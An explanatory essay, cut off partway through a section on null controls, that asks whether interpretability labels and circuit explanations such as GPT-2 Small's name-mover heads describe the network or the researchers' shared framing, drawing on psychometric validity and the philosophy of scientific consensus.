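# Do interpretability explanations describe the model or the researchers' shared framing?

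## What does a feature label or a circuit explanation claim?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Developers design a training process that adjusts millions or billions of numerical parameters, but they do not know in advance why the resulting network will perform well. Interpretability researchers identify parts of the trained network and give them names such as "deception feature" or "name-mover head". Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the work into three steps: break the network into components, describe what each component does, and test whether the description is correct.

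People choose the names, or prompt language models to generate them, using vocabulary that existed before anyone examined the network. Researchers may therefore accept a name because it fits what the network computes, but they may also accept it because it fits their shared framing, which is the set of concepts, methods and expectations they already have in common and build into their tools.

### Activations, directions and superposition

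A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Inside the model, each token position has a vector, a long list of numbers that successive layers read from and add to. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. The numbers the model computes at any point in the network for a given input are its activations at that point.

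Each layer of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, has two kinds of component, attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention heads move information between positions. A head assigns a weight to each token so far, uses those weights to mix the content stored at the tokens' positions, and adds a transformed version of the mixture to the current position. MLPs are blocks of simple units called neurons, and they work on one position at a time. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers have studied heavily, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads.

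Single neurons work badly as units of study because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Attention heads can be polysemantic too, as Sharkey and colleagues note, so the network's computation may not divide neatly into the parts that engineers built into the architecture.

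Many researchers look for directions instead. If a layer's activations are 1,000 numbers, they mark a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern across the 1,000 numbers, which an input can produce strongly, weakly or not at all. A feature is a direction or unit that someone claims stands for one thing the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Researchers are already making a choice when they pick a unit of analysis, and the field has no settled formal definition of a feature to guide them.

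A 1,000-dimensional space has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but a language model plausibly represents many more things than that. The superposition hypothesis is that the network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*, but cautioned that it was unclear how much carries over to real ones. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) survey later work in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* and adopt a definition that requires the directions to overlap and a single decoder to be able to recover every feature's value to within a stated tolerance.

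Their example of three features in two dimensions shows how that is possible. The three feature directions have length 1 and sit at 120 degrees to one another, so the dot product of any two is −½. If only the first feature is active, with value t, reading along the three directions gives t, −t/2 and −t/2. A rule that turns negative readings into zero (a ReLU) then recovers the correct values exactly: t, 0 and 0. If two features are active with value t, each comes back at half its value, and if all three are, the vectors cancel, leaving the same activation as if none were. This arrangement is therefore useful only when features are sparse, meaning that they are seldom active together. Polysemantic neurons alone do not prove that a network uses it, because two perpendicular feature directions at 45 degrees to the neuron axes also make each neuron respond to both features, even though the directions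 do not overlap.

### The sparse autoencoder

If a network stores features in superposition, nobody can read them off its neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, small network that researchers train to find the directions. It rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The vectors d₁ to dₘ are the dictionary directions, b is a constant offset, and the numbers z₁ to zₘ give the amount of each direction present. An encoder computes these amounts as z = f(Wx + c), where f is a simple function such as the ReLU and W and c are learned. The dictionary is typically 16 to 64 times larger than the number of dimensions, but for any one input nearly all the z's are zero. Training minimises the following quantity, averaged over many activations:

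‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many directions at once, with λ setting the weight of the second relative to the first. Some later variants instead fix the number of active directions.

This formula doesn't refer to meaning or to what the rest of the network does with a direction. The method assumes that the directions it finds match the network's own features, an assumption that *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) makes explicit. Early results gave people reason to try the method. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. Anthropic, where they worked, reported more than 4,000 features from a layer of 512 neurons.

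Anyone training an SAE must choose a model layer, a dictionary size, how many directions can be active at a time, and the training text. Each choice affects which directions the SAE finds. For their main runs, Korznikov and colleagues used layer 12 of the 26 in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and a dictionary of 73,728 directions, of which between 80 and 320 could be active at a time. They trained on 500 million tokens of web text. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case in which SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text generally had no good direction for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text did. They consider this dependence undesirable in a method that people hoped would find the fundamental units of a network's computation.

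### From a direction to a label

A trained dictionary is a list of numbered directions with no labels. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built a widely used type of pipeline that writes the labels, and estimated its cost at $200 per million features. One of their features, for example, received a label about buffers.

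The pipeline first runs the model over 10 million tokens of web text and records where each feature is active. The choice of text affects how many features are ever active. In the larger of two dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the features were never active on this sample, compared with 1% on text that more closely resembles the model's training data.

Next, the pipeline picks 40 excerpts of 32 tokens on which the feature is active, marks the active tokens, and passes the excerpts to a second language model, the explainer, here Llama 3.1 70B. The explainer is instructed to describe briefly what the examples have in common. It may skip uninformative examples, and it is told "Do not make lists of possible interpretations." Every feature therefore gets a single tidy phrase, and the separate scoring step has to identify the phrases that fit badly.

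The label depends on which 40 excerpts the explainer gets. When the researchers used only the excerpts with the strongest activity, the label described "the concept of a buffer", something that separates or protects one thing from another. When they sampled from the feature's whole range of activity, the label still mentioned buffers, zones and cushions, but it added "buff", "buffs" and Buffy, the television character. Judging by the second label, the feature seems to respond to a string of letters at least as much as to an idea. For another feature, however, the strongest excerpts produced a label about food and leftovers that predicted activity well, while the wider sample produced a vague one about prepositions and articles that predicted it barely better than chance.

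To score a label, the pipeline gives it to a language model together with new excerpts and checks how well that model can predict the feature's activity. This yields an auto-interpretability score, of which there are several kinds:

- In *simulation*, the scorer predicts how strongly the feature is active on each token, and the score is the correlation with the true values.
- In *detection*, the scorer decides for each whole excerpt whether the feature is active anywhere in it.
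- In *fuzzing*, the scorer sees excerpts with certain tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right places.

The narrow buffer label scored 0.80 in fuzzing and 0.74 in detection; the wide one scored 0.95 and 0.93. Randomly assigned labels score about 0.51, and typical labels in the study scored around 0.75 on both measures. The two scores can also differ widely for the same label. A feature labelled as verbs that link a subject to additional information scored 0.9 in fuzzing but 0.43 in detection, because the label gave the right kind of word but almost no information about the context. If the scorer compares active excerpts only with random ones, a label that gives the right word but the wrong circumstances can still score well, since the word will seldom appear in the random excerpts. Even a score near 0.9 measures only how well the label predicts when the feature is active.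 Paulo and colleagues found a feature that has no simple description in terms of its inputs but makes the model output words related to reputation when it is active.

Researchers have since used language models to automate more of the procedure. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an agent that proposes, refines and ranks hypotheses about a feature by itself. Its instructions describe the task as interpreting the "linguistic and semantic patterns" that Gemma-2-2B has learned, which fixes the kind of answer the agent should give before it looks at any data.

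### Ablation, patching and steering

Recording activations yields correlations. To find out whether a component affects the output, researchers change it and let the rest of the network run. They have three main ways to do this.

Ablation removes a component's output. The simplest version sets the output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts of the network may rely on the component's usual output as a constant background. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found zero ablation noisy and used the component's average output over a reference set of inputs instead. This removes only what varies across the set, so the choice of reference set determines what the ablation removes.

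Patching replaces a component's output with the value it takes on a different input. If the two inputs differ in one respect, a change in the model's answer suggests that the component carries information about that difference. Steering adds a direction to the activations, or amplifies one already there, while the model produces text. The experimenter chooses the strength, and strong enough steering makes almost any direction look meaningful, because the model produces much the same output whatever the prompt. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions only at equal strength, measured by how much they shift the model's output probabilities.

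Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use refusal to show what these experiments add. If the activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, researchers can say that refusal is decodable from that layer. If changing the activations also changes how often the model refuses, they can say that this intervention affects refusal under the conditions tested, but not yet that the layer contains *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold up against new attempts to trick the model.

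### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 Small

A circuit is a subset of a network's components, with their connections, that someone claims carries out one task. The best-known example in a language model comes from Wang and colleagues, who studied how GPT-2 Small continues a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer should be "Mary". They chose this task, called indirect object identification (IOI), partly because a person can write down a procedure that solves it: find the names, strike out any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. A task that the model solved by a method with no such summary would therefore have been a poor candidate for the study.

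They generated prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. They measured success by the logit difference, the gap between the raw scores the model gives to the two names. Over 100,000 prompts, the average gap was 3.56, and the model ranked the correct name above the other 99.3% of the time. But the average probability of the correct name was only 49%, so measuring probability instead would have made the model's predictions look less certain.

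For each prompt they also made a partner with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so it had no correct answer. Then they worked backwards from the output, using a method they call path patching. They replaced the contribution of one attention head at a time with its contribution from the partner prompt, but only along the direct route from that head to the final scores, not the routes through other heads. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the number before the point gives the layer) caused a large drop in the logit difference, and patching 10.7 and 11.10 caused a large rise. The researchers used their judgement to decide how large an effect had to be for a head to count as part of the circuit.

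The three heads that helped the correct answer put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the indirect object, "Mary". The researchers hypothesized from this that the heads attend to the correct name and copy whatever they attend to, and called them Name Mover Heads. The paper introduces this label before presenting two further tests. In the first, the more weight a head put on a name, the more it raised that name's score, with a correlation above 0.81. In the second, the researchers calculated what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

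Applying the same procedure one step further back, the researchers found four heads that influence where the name movers attend. With those four patched, the name movers put more weight on the first "John" and less on "Mary", so the researchers named them S-Inhibition Heads, where S is the subject of the sentence. Earlier in the circuit, some heads attend from the second "John" to the first (Duplicate Token Heads), and others attend to the token after the first "John" (Induction Heads), with the help of Previous Token Heads. The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes, and its three main classes correspond to the three steps of the written procedure. It leaves out MLPs because the researchers chose to explain attention heads. Ablating most MLPs one at a time did little harm, but ablating all those after the first layer together left the model unable to do the task.

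The circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference when every head outside it was ablated. This is a measure of its faithfulness, or how much of the network's behaviour it reproduces alone. A stricter test removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checks whether the two still behave alike. They did when the heads were chosen at random, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal made the two differ by up to 3.09, nearly the model's entire original logit difference. The circuit explanation also led to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, then repeating the other name as well should make it choose the wrong name more often. With an extra sentence about Mary, the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally and 0.4% when the extra sentence was about John. Wang and colleagues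 acknowledge that someone could have thought of such sentences without knowing the circuit.

### Measurement and name

The circuit paper reports its measurements next to its names, so readers can separate the two. The table separates them for three classes of head and for the narrow buffer label.

| What the researchers measured | The name | What the name adds |
|---|---|---|
| Patching three heads lowers the score gap; on IOI prompts they attend mostly to the correct name; what they write favours the name they attend to | Name mover | Moving names is what these heads are for |
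| Patching four heads shifts the name movers' attention towards the first "John" | S-inhibition | Their job is to suppress the subject |
| Two heads attend from a repeated token to its earlier occurrence, in random sequences as well | Duplicate token | They detect repetition and signal it |
| With the label in hand, a language model picks out the excerpts on which a direction is active, with 74% accuracy | "The concept of a buffer" | The network represents this concept |

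The entries in the right-hand column may well be true, but they go further than those in the left-hand column because they make claims about function, inputs outside the test set, or concepts. Wang and colleagues list two checks of the duplicate token heads' claimed function that they did not have time to run. The name "induction heads" comes from earlier research, where heads of this type predict how a repeated sequence continues. In the IOI circuit, the induction heads supply information about position, and Wang and colleagues say they have not investigated how. The label "backup name mover" covers eight heads that take over when the name movers are removed, but only four of them closely resemble name movers before the removal.

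A component's published name is easier to repeat than the measurements behind it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) introduces the name movers in passing as the heads "responsible for getting the right answer", treating this as an established fact. Later checks sometimes show that a name overstates what a head does. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) examined a head in another small model, Pythia-160M, that earlier work had described as a previous-token head. On 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token in 42% of cases.

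Shi and colleagues offer a scale for the distance between the two columns. The weakest claim is that the activations contain some information about a property. Next come the claims that a decoder can read the property accurately, that the network stores it along the specific direction one has found, and that a reconstruction can replace the original activations without changing the model's behaviour. A stronger claim is that intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the pathway one has described. The strongest is that the explanation predicts what will happen in situations it was not fitted to. A label can score well without getting far up this scale, since the network may not use a feature that words describe well. Interventions and one successful prediction place the IOI circuit higher, though it fails its own hardest test.

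There are two hypotheses about any accepted label or circuit explanation. The first is that it is true of the network, meaning that the part does what the name describes, including on inputs and under interventions that weren't used to choose the name. The second is that people accept it because of shared framing. In that case, researchers with the same concepts, tasks and methods, assisted by language models that have learned the same vocabulary, would have chosen much the same name whether or not it was true.

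An explanation can describe the model and also reflect the researchers' shared framing. The IOI researchers chose a task with a readable solution, looked for heads that could carry it out, and named the heads after the steps of that solution. The heads they called name movers may still move names. A label can fit the researchers' expectations and be true, and predicting some activations doesn't show that it is independent of those expectations. Distinguishing the two hypotheses requires a test whose expected result differs depending on whether the label is true of the network or only agreed upon by researchers.

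## When is agreement among researchers evidence about the network?

If several researchers accept the same label, their agreement may be evidence that the label is true. The strength of this evidence depends on what they think the label describes and how likely they would have been to agree if the label were false.

### Three views of what an explanation describes

On the realist view, a trained network already contains an explanation of its behaviour, and researchers try to extract it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue for this view on the grounds that networks generalise. A network that does well on inputs it has never seen must have learned regularities in its training data, whereas a network trained on randomised data can only memorise. Learning those regularities leaves structure inside the network. Ayonrinde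 and Jaburi use the term ur-explanation for the ideal account of a network's behaviour in terms of that structure, and argue that it is unique.

They then define *explanatory faithfulness*. An explanation is faithful in this sense, for a given set of inputs, to the extent that the activations it predicts at each layer match the network's. This is stricter than the faithfulness score of the indirect object circuit, which compares only outputs. Suppose one person thinks GPT-2 Small solves the task by looking for the name that occurs once, and another thinks it finds the subject of the last clause and outputs the other name. Both procedures give "Mary" on every standard prompt. A realist will reply that the network still computes its answer in some particular way, so at least one of these people is wrong about the steps. On this view, agreement is fallible evidence about a fact, like agreement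 about a planet's orbit.

But the definition is hard to apply to most labels, because nobody can use a label like "the concept of a buffer" to predict activations until someone decides which numbers at which layer it refers to. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also concede that a network may rely on memorised answers or faulty rules of thumb, and they treat it as a conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that generalising networks learn.

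The operational view makes a much smaller claim. The physicist Percy Bridgman proposed in 1927 that a scientific concept is just the operations used to measure it, so that length is what a ruler measures. Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for evaluating claims about circuits, applies the idea to "the IOI circuit", which on this reading means whatever activation patching returns. This view is appealing because anyone can check such a claim by repeating the procedure, without having to settle what a feature really is. If two methods return different heads, they have measured different things. Agreement between two teams that both used patching shows only that patching gives repeatable results.

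But people who name a component usually expect the name to apply on new prompts too. If "name mover" is defined only by past patching results, calling head 9.9 a name mover gives no reason to expect it to move names in prompts nobody has tried. The framework's own position is a moderate realism, in which circuits are real but the tools for finding them are fallible.

On the relational view, which Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji (2026) defend in *Emergent, not Immanent*, explanations do not exist before someone looks for them. They emerge from the model, the people, the datasets, the tools and the social setting together. The paper rejects three assumptions it finds in most work on explaining AI: that the thing to be explained exists within the model, that researchers can discover at least some of it, and that the tools and the human explainer have a negligible effect on it. The relational view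 comes from the philosopher Karen Barad, who built on Niels Bohr's account of quantum experiments. When particles pass through two slits, an interference pattern appears or disappears depending on whether the experimenter tries to measure which slit each particle went through. Barad concludes that one cannot fully separate the observer and the apparatus from what they observe.

Interpretability offers some support for this view. SAEs trained on chat-formatted text learned a direction for refusal that SAEs trained on ordinary text generally lacked, and Paulo and colleagues got a different label for their buffer feature when they chose the excerpts differently. In cases like these, it is hard to say what the explanation was before anyone chose the text and the tool. For a relationalist, agreement shows that a particular arrangement of model, tools and people consistently produces the same explanation.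 Another arrangement might produce a different, equally legitimate one, which is why Morreale and colleagues want interfaces to present several explanations, including contrasting ones.

Bohr's example also shows the limits of the view. An experimenter can affect whether the bands appear by choosing the apparatus, but cannot choose where they fall. Observation affects a network even less than it affects a particle, because recording a network's activations does not change them.

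In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) take a position between the realist and relational ones. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and molecules without asking which level is the true one, and Williams and colleagues think researchers should likewise stop looking for one true way to divide up a network. They would judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Several divisions might do well by that standard, though none is guaranteed to.

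People who hold any of these views can test a label by intervening on the network. Realists and pluralists would both call a label bad if it led people to expect the wrong results. A relationalist can accept the intervention as one more arrangement in which the label failed, and an operationalist can test the label once someone has added a prediction to the definition. So we can ask whether agreement is a sign of successful predictions without first deciding what explanations are.

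### Reliability and validity

Psychologists faced a similar problem in measuring traits such as honesty, which nobody can observe directly. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) defined reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and said that validity requires agreement when the methods are as different as possible. Because methods can be more or less independent, they placed reliability and validity on a continuum.

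If two language models read the same 40 excerpts and write the same label, their agreement shows reliability and little else. If a label written from excerpts correctly predicted what happens when someone removes the feature, that would be closer to showing validity. A very reliable procedure can still be invalid, because whatever causes it to err will cause the same error each time.

Campbell and Fiske's way of detecting this is to measure several traits by several methods and put all the correlations in one matrix. They look for four things:

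- Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate well above zero.
- They should correlate more strongly than measures that share neither trait nor method.
- They should also correlate more strongly than measures of different traits by the same method.
- The traits should relate to one another in much the same pattern whichever method one uses.

One of Campbell and Fiske's examples uses data published in 1934 on schoolchildren's courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive. The children rated one another and took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. Correlations between *different* traits within the peer ratings ran from 0.63 to 0.78, nearly as high as the ratings' own reliabilities of 0.74 to 0.89. Correlations between the peer ratings and the association test for the *same* trait ran from only 0.10 to 0.16. The comparison suggests that children rated a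 classmate highly on everything or on nothing. Without the association test, the peer ratings would have seemed consistent and perhaps informative. Campbell and Fiske use the term *method variance* for the part of a score that comes from how it was measured, and they found that it dominated much of the published research.

Mechanistic Validity carries the matrix over to circuits by treating each circuit as a trait and each discovery method as a method. Write r for the agreement between two results. The requirement for circuits i and j and methods a and b is then:

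r(i by a, i by b) > r(i by a, j by b)

In the framework's made-up example, patching finds the 26 heads of the indirect object circuit, and a method that inspects only the weights finds 24 heads, 20 of them the same. The overlap is 20 of the 30 heads that appear in either set, or 0.67. This is far above chance, since random sets of 26 and 24 from GPT-2 Small's 144 heads would share about four heads and overlap by about 0.09. Chance is the wrong comparison, though, because the two methods could beat it merely by picking out heads that are active in every task. They would be doing that if the heads that patching finds for this task overlapped just as much with the heads that the weights method finds for a different language task.

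The framework also describes two cases in which agreement between methods is nearly worthless. In the first, one method's output is the other's input. In the second, both methods share the assumption that decides which components they select, as when two gradient-based methods both treat the network as approximately linear. How much separate runs, methods and teams agree is an empirical question, but high agreement means little until we know what they had in common.

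### When a consensus indicates knowledge

Philosophers have asked more generally when agreement is evidence. Alvin Goldman argued that a second person's agreement with a first adds weight only if the second person was more likely to agree if the claim was true than if it was false. If a group blindly follows a guru, its members' agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's word. Miller (2013), in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, argues that Goldman is wrong to require independence between individuals, because scientists who criticise each other and divide up the work often reach better conclusions than isolated scientists do.

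In 2003, Aviezer Tucker applied the demand to groups instead of individuals. He argued that shared knowledge is the best explanation of a consensus when nobody coerced it, the group is large, and no subgroup shares a bias, interest or ideology that could explain the agreement instead. This reasoning resembles a controlled experiment, where researchers attribute an effect to the only thing the subjects share.

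Miller replies with the example of stomach ulcers. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, researchers agreed that excess acid caused them. An influential 1954 paper had apparently refuted the rival bacterial theory, standard physiology implied that bacteria couldn't live in the stomach, and drug companies were selling antacids that patients had to keep taking. These separate influences all favoured the same false conclusion. In 1984 Barry Marshall made his case for the bacterial theory by infecting himself with the suspected bacterium and curing himself with antibiotics, and he later shared a Nobel Prize for the work. Researchers can therefore agree on something false even if they don't all share a single bias.

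Tucker thought it very unlikely that many different biases would all happen to favor the same conclusion. Miller answers that this is true only of complete unanimity, which is rare whatever the cause. If each of 100 people has a 95% chance of accepting a claim, the chance that all of them accept it is below 1%, but the chance that more than 90 do is close to 100%. The ulcer consensus also had dissenters.

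Miller proposes three conditions, each of which a consensus can meet to a greater or lesser degree. The members must share standards of evidence and a formalism, so that they are agreeing about the same thing. Their evidence must come from varied sources that all seem to support the same conclusion, and they must not have dismissed contrary evidence. The members must also be socially diverse. Miller defends this last condition by imagining a consensus that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer. In this example, epidemiologists and chemists have both found evidence for the claim, and their studies appear to share no faulty assumption. Then we learn that tobacco companies supported all the studies. The published evidence hasn't changed, but the companies' support now explains the agreement better than the truth of the claim would.

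The requirement of a shared formalism shows that some agreements in interpretability cover very little. Williams and colleagues point out that "feature" sometimes means something inside the model, such as a direction, and sometimes what the direction represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Two researchers who both accept a "deception feature" may agree only that the direction exists and is active on certain texts. Miller would limit the consensus to what they share. Physicists all use the same mathematics for quantum mechanics but disagree about what it implies about the world, and he thinks only the mathematics can count as their joint knowledge. For a circuit, the shared part is likely to be the measurements and may not include the name.

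Diversity is harder to achieve. Using language models as additional labellers contributes little if they learned their concepts from the same kind of writing that the researchers read. In *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, Miller reports Jacob Stegenga's objection that diversity is useful but not necessary in principle, because sufficiently rigorous methods of assessing evidence can constrain people's judgement instead. Whether or not Stegenga is right in general, his approach is more practical here, because interpretability researchers cannot quickly change who works in their field or what everyone has read, but they can choose tests on which their expectations have less influence.

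### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how much a shared framing can matter. Suppose a label has a prior probability p = 0.5 of being true. A researcher who examines it will accept it with probability a = 0.9 if it is true and b = 0.3 if it is false. If n researchers judge independently and all accept it, Bayes' theorem gives:

P(true | n acceptances) = p·aⁿ / [p·aⁿ + (1 − p)·bⁿ]

For three researchers, a³ = 0.729 and b³ = 0.027, so the probability that the label is true rises from 0.5 to 0.729 / 0.756, or about 0.96.

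Now suppose there is also a probability s = 0.5 that a shared framing makes all of them accept the label whatever the network does. In the formula, aⁿ becomes s + (1 − s)aⁿ, and bⁿ becomes s + (1 − s)bⁿ. For three researchers this gives:

P(true | 3 acceptances) = 0.8645 / (0.8645 + 0.5135) ≈ 0.63

This is less than the 0.75 that one researcher known to be independent would give. If ten researchers all accept the label, the probability falls to about 0.57, because ten independent people who each have a 10% chance of rejecting a true label would seldom all accept it. Ten acceptances out of ten therefore suggest that the shared framing influenced the researchers. If nine accepted the label and one rejected it, the probability would be above 0.999, because in this model a rejection is possible only if the researchers judged independently.

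Real framings are less absolute than the one in the example and influence some people more than others, so the example doesn't show that dissent is always good news. But agreement still supports a label only to the extent that it was more likely if the label is true than if it is false. A shared framing brings those two probabilities closer together, even when the label is true. Miller would call such a consensus lucky, because its members would have held the same view if it had been false. His example of this kind of luck is someone who reads the right time from a broken watch.

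### Conditions for a discriminating test

More opinions cannot remove s from the formula, so researchers need another kind of evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an experiment has a particular result with probability 0.8 if the label is true and 0.1 if it is false, whatever anyone expects. Getting that result after the three doubtful acceptances would multiply the odds by eight and raise the probability from 0.63 to about 0.93. A test has to meet three conditions to keep those two probabilities far apart.

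Agreement among researchers is evidence about the network only when the network determines the result they agree on. A reader's impression that an explanation makes sense doesn't meet this condition, and neither does a picture that would have looked the same for another network. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes how researchers on image classifiers learned this from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision, such as a cat's ears. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that many saliency methods gave nearly identical maps before and after they reset all the network's parameters. Leavitt and Morcos write that the methods "provided the answer we wanted to hear". The maps often resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no trained network,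 and they looked reasonable to almost everyone because people naturally notice edges.

Researchers must also state the prediction before they see the result. Leavitt and Morcos thought the field's main fault in 2020 was a shortage of falsifiable hypotheses, and they wanted researchers to say which outcomes would support a hypothesis and which would count against it. Mechanistic Validity makes this a rule for claims about circuits, which cannot advance beyond "proposed" unless someone has named the measure, the threshold and the dataset in advance. Without such a rule, researchers can call a circuit "distributed" if it reproduces little of the behaviour and "general-purpose" if it also works on unrelated tasks, so a false label is as likely to pass the test as a true one.

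The remaining condition is that people who hold the framing could not have predicted the result from the inputs and the model's behaviour alone. Suppose someone labels a direction "French" after reading French excerpts, then predicts that it will be active on more French text. The result depends on the network, and the prediction came before the test. But a direction that responds only to accented letters would also pass, and anyone who had seen the excerpts would have made the same prediction. The test therefore gives some information about the texts but little about what the model uses the direction for.

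One prediction about the indirect object circuit was that an extra sentence about Mary would lead GPT-2 Small to the wrong name more often, and it did. The network determined that result. The result is also evidence against the rival idea that the model finds the subject of the last clause, since the extra sentence leaves that clause unchanged. But someone who knew nothing about the circuit and only suspected that the model tracks repetition would have made the same prediction, so the result supports that suspicion more than it supports the roles assigned to particular heads.

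A harder test would use the circuit itself. The researchers could run the model on the prompt with the extra sentence about Mary, but replace the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads with those from the version with an extra sentence about John. They would predict that the model will go back to choosing "Mary" most of the time, set the required rate beforehand, and patch four other heads from the same layers for comparison. Nobody could work out from the prompts and the model's answers alone that patching the S-inhibition heads should have this effect when patching the other four should not.

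Passing a test of this kind still wouldn't establish everything a name implies. A different explanation might predict the same result, and proofs show that more than one explanation can satisfy some of the standards in use. But the test would provide evidence beyond what people could produce merely by agreeing with each other.

### Does theory decide the result in advance?

Some philosophers would say that no test can meet these conditions, because all observation depends on theory. Pierre Duhem and W. V. O. Quine argued that nobody can test a hypothesis by itself. Suppose researchers remove an attention head and the model's behavior doesn't change. The head may not belong to the circuit, but removal may also have been the wrong intervention, or the prompts may not have engaged the mechanism. The researchers chose the prompts, the intervention and the measure with a theory in mind. According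 to this objection, the result therefore always depends on their framing as well as on the network.

Researchers do choose the procedure, and the conditions have to allow for that. Once the procedure is chosen, the network determines the result. Wang and colleagues chose to write an extra sentence and count wrong answers, and another group might have chosen differently, but after making that choice they had no control over how many wrong answers there would be. The conditions require only that the theory behind a procedure leaves open which result will occur. Researchers can check this by applying the same procedure to a different network. Saliency methods failed this check because they gave almost the same maps when the network had changed completely.

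Varying the procedure also helps. Miller notes that a pattern seen under several types of microscope is probably not a by-product of how one of them works. The instruments depend on different theories, and it would be a coincidence if all those theories were wrong in ways that produced the same picture. Researchers could similarly test a claim about a circuit by intervening on the network, inspecting its weights, and trying new inputs. If just one of these tests failed unexpectedly, they would have reason to doubt that method before doubting the claim.

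This reply is weaker when every available method shares an assumption. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues that methods can commit their users to views that few would defend if stated explicitly. Researchers who rank SAE directions by how well people can interpret the examples that activate them are assuming, in practice, that each direction stands for something recognisable in the input. A network might instead use a direction to count how often it has repeated some internal step. The counter would be essential to the computation, but its examples would look like noise. Researchers would give it a low score and disregard it, and the directions that fit their assumption would come to seem typical of how networks work.

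The label on a recognisable feature could meet all three conditions and be true, and researchers could still be wrong to think that most of the network consists of such features. No test of an accepted label would reveal that mistake. The conditions apply only to explanations that someone has already proposed, so a shared framing can still influence which explanations people propose.

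## Do the methods also find explanations where there is nothing to find?

In a null control, researchers run an interpretability method on a network that has learned nothing, to see how much the method's results on a trained network depend on what that network learned. If feature labels score 0.8 on both a trained language model and a copy with random parameters, the score is not evidence that the labels describe something the model learned.

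A null control estimates how often a method gives a positive result when the claim is false. Suppose 80% of features from a trained model reach a certain score, as do 75% of features from a random model (these numbers are invented). If a feature reaches that score, the odds that it reflects something learned increase by a factor of only 1.07.

### The dead salmon and the saliency maps

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found small regions of the salmon's brain whose signal significantly predicted the emotional situations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) attributes the error to a failure to correct for multiple comparisons. If an analyst tests 10,000 regions and accepts any result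 with a one in a thousand chance of arising by accident, about ten regions will pass even with no brain activity, and a stricter threshold would remove them.

Some saliency maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues reset the network. These maps failed for a different reason. They followed edges that were actually in the picture, so a stricter threshold wouldn't have helped.

Sparse autoencoders can have both problems. A dictionary has tens of thousands of directions, so one could easily match a concept by chance, and text already has plenty of structure before any network processes it.

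### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this control on Pythia, a family of open language models. They used sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared the trained models with four altered versions:

- *Re-randomised, including embeddings.* Random numbers replace all the parameters, including the embeddings, which are the vectors that represent tokens on entry to the model. Each weight matrix keeps its trained mean and variance.
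- *Re-randomised, excluding embeddings.* The model keeps its trained embeddings and output matrix, and everything between them is random.
- *Step 0.* The model has the parameters it started with before training.
- *Noise control.* The model keeps its trained parameters, but every occurrence of a token gets a fresh random vector, so two occurrences of the same word have nothing in common.

They trained a separate SAE for each layer they studied, using 100 million tokens of web text. Each dictionary had 64 times as many directions as the layer had dimensions, with 32 active at a time. For each SAE they sampled 100 features, which Llama 3.1 70B labelled and scored, mainly by fuzzing. They report the scores as AUROC, which here is the probability that the scorer ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

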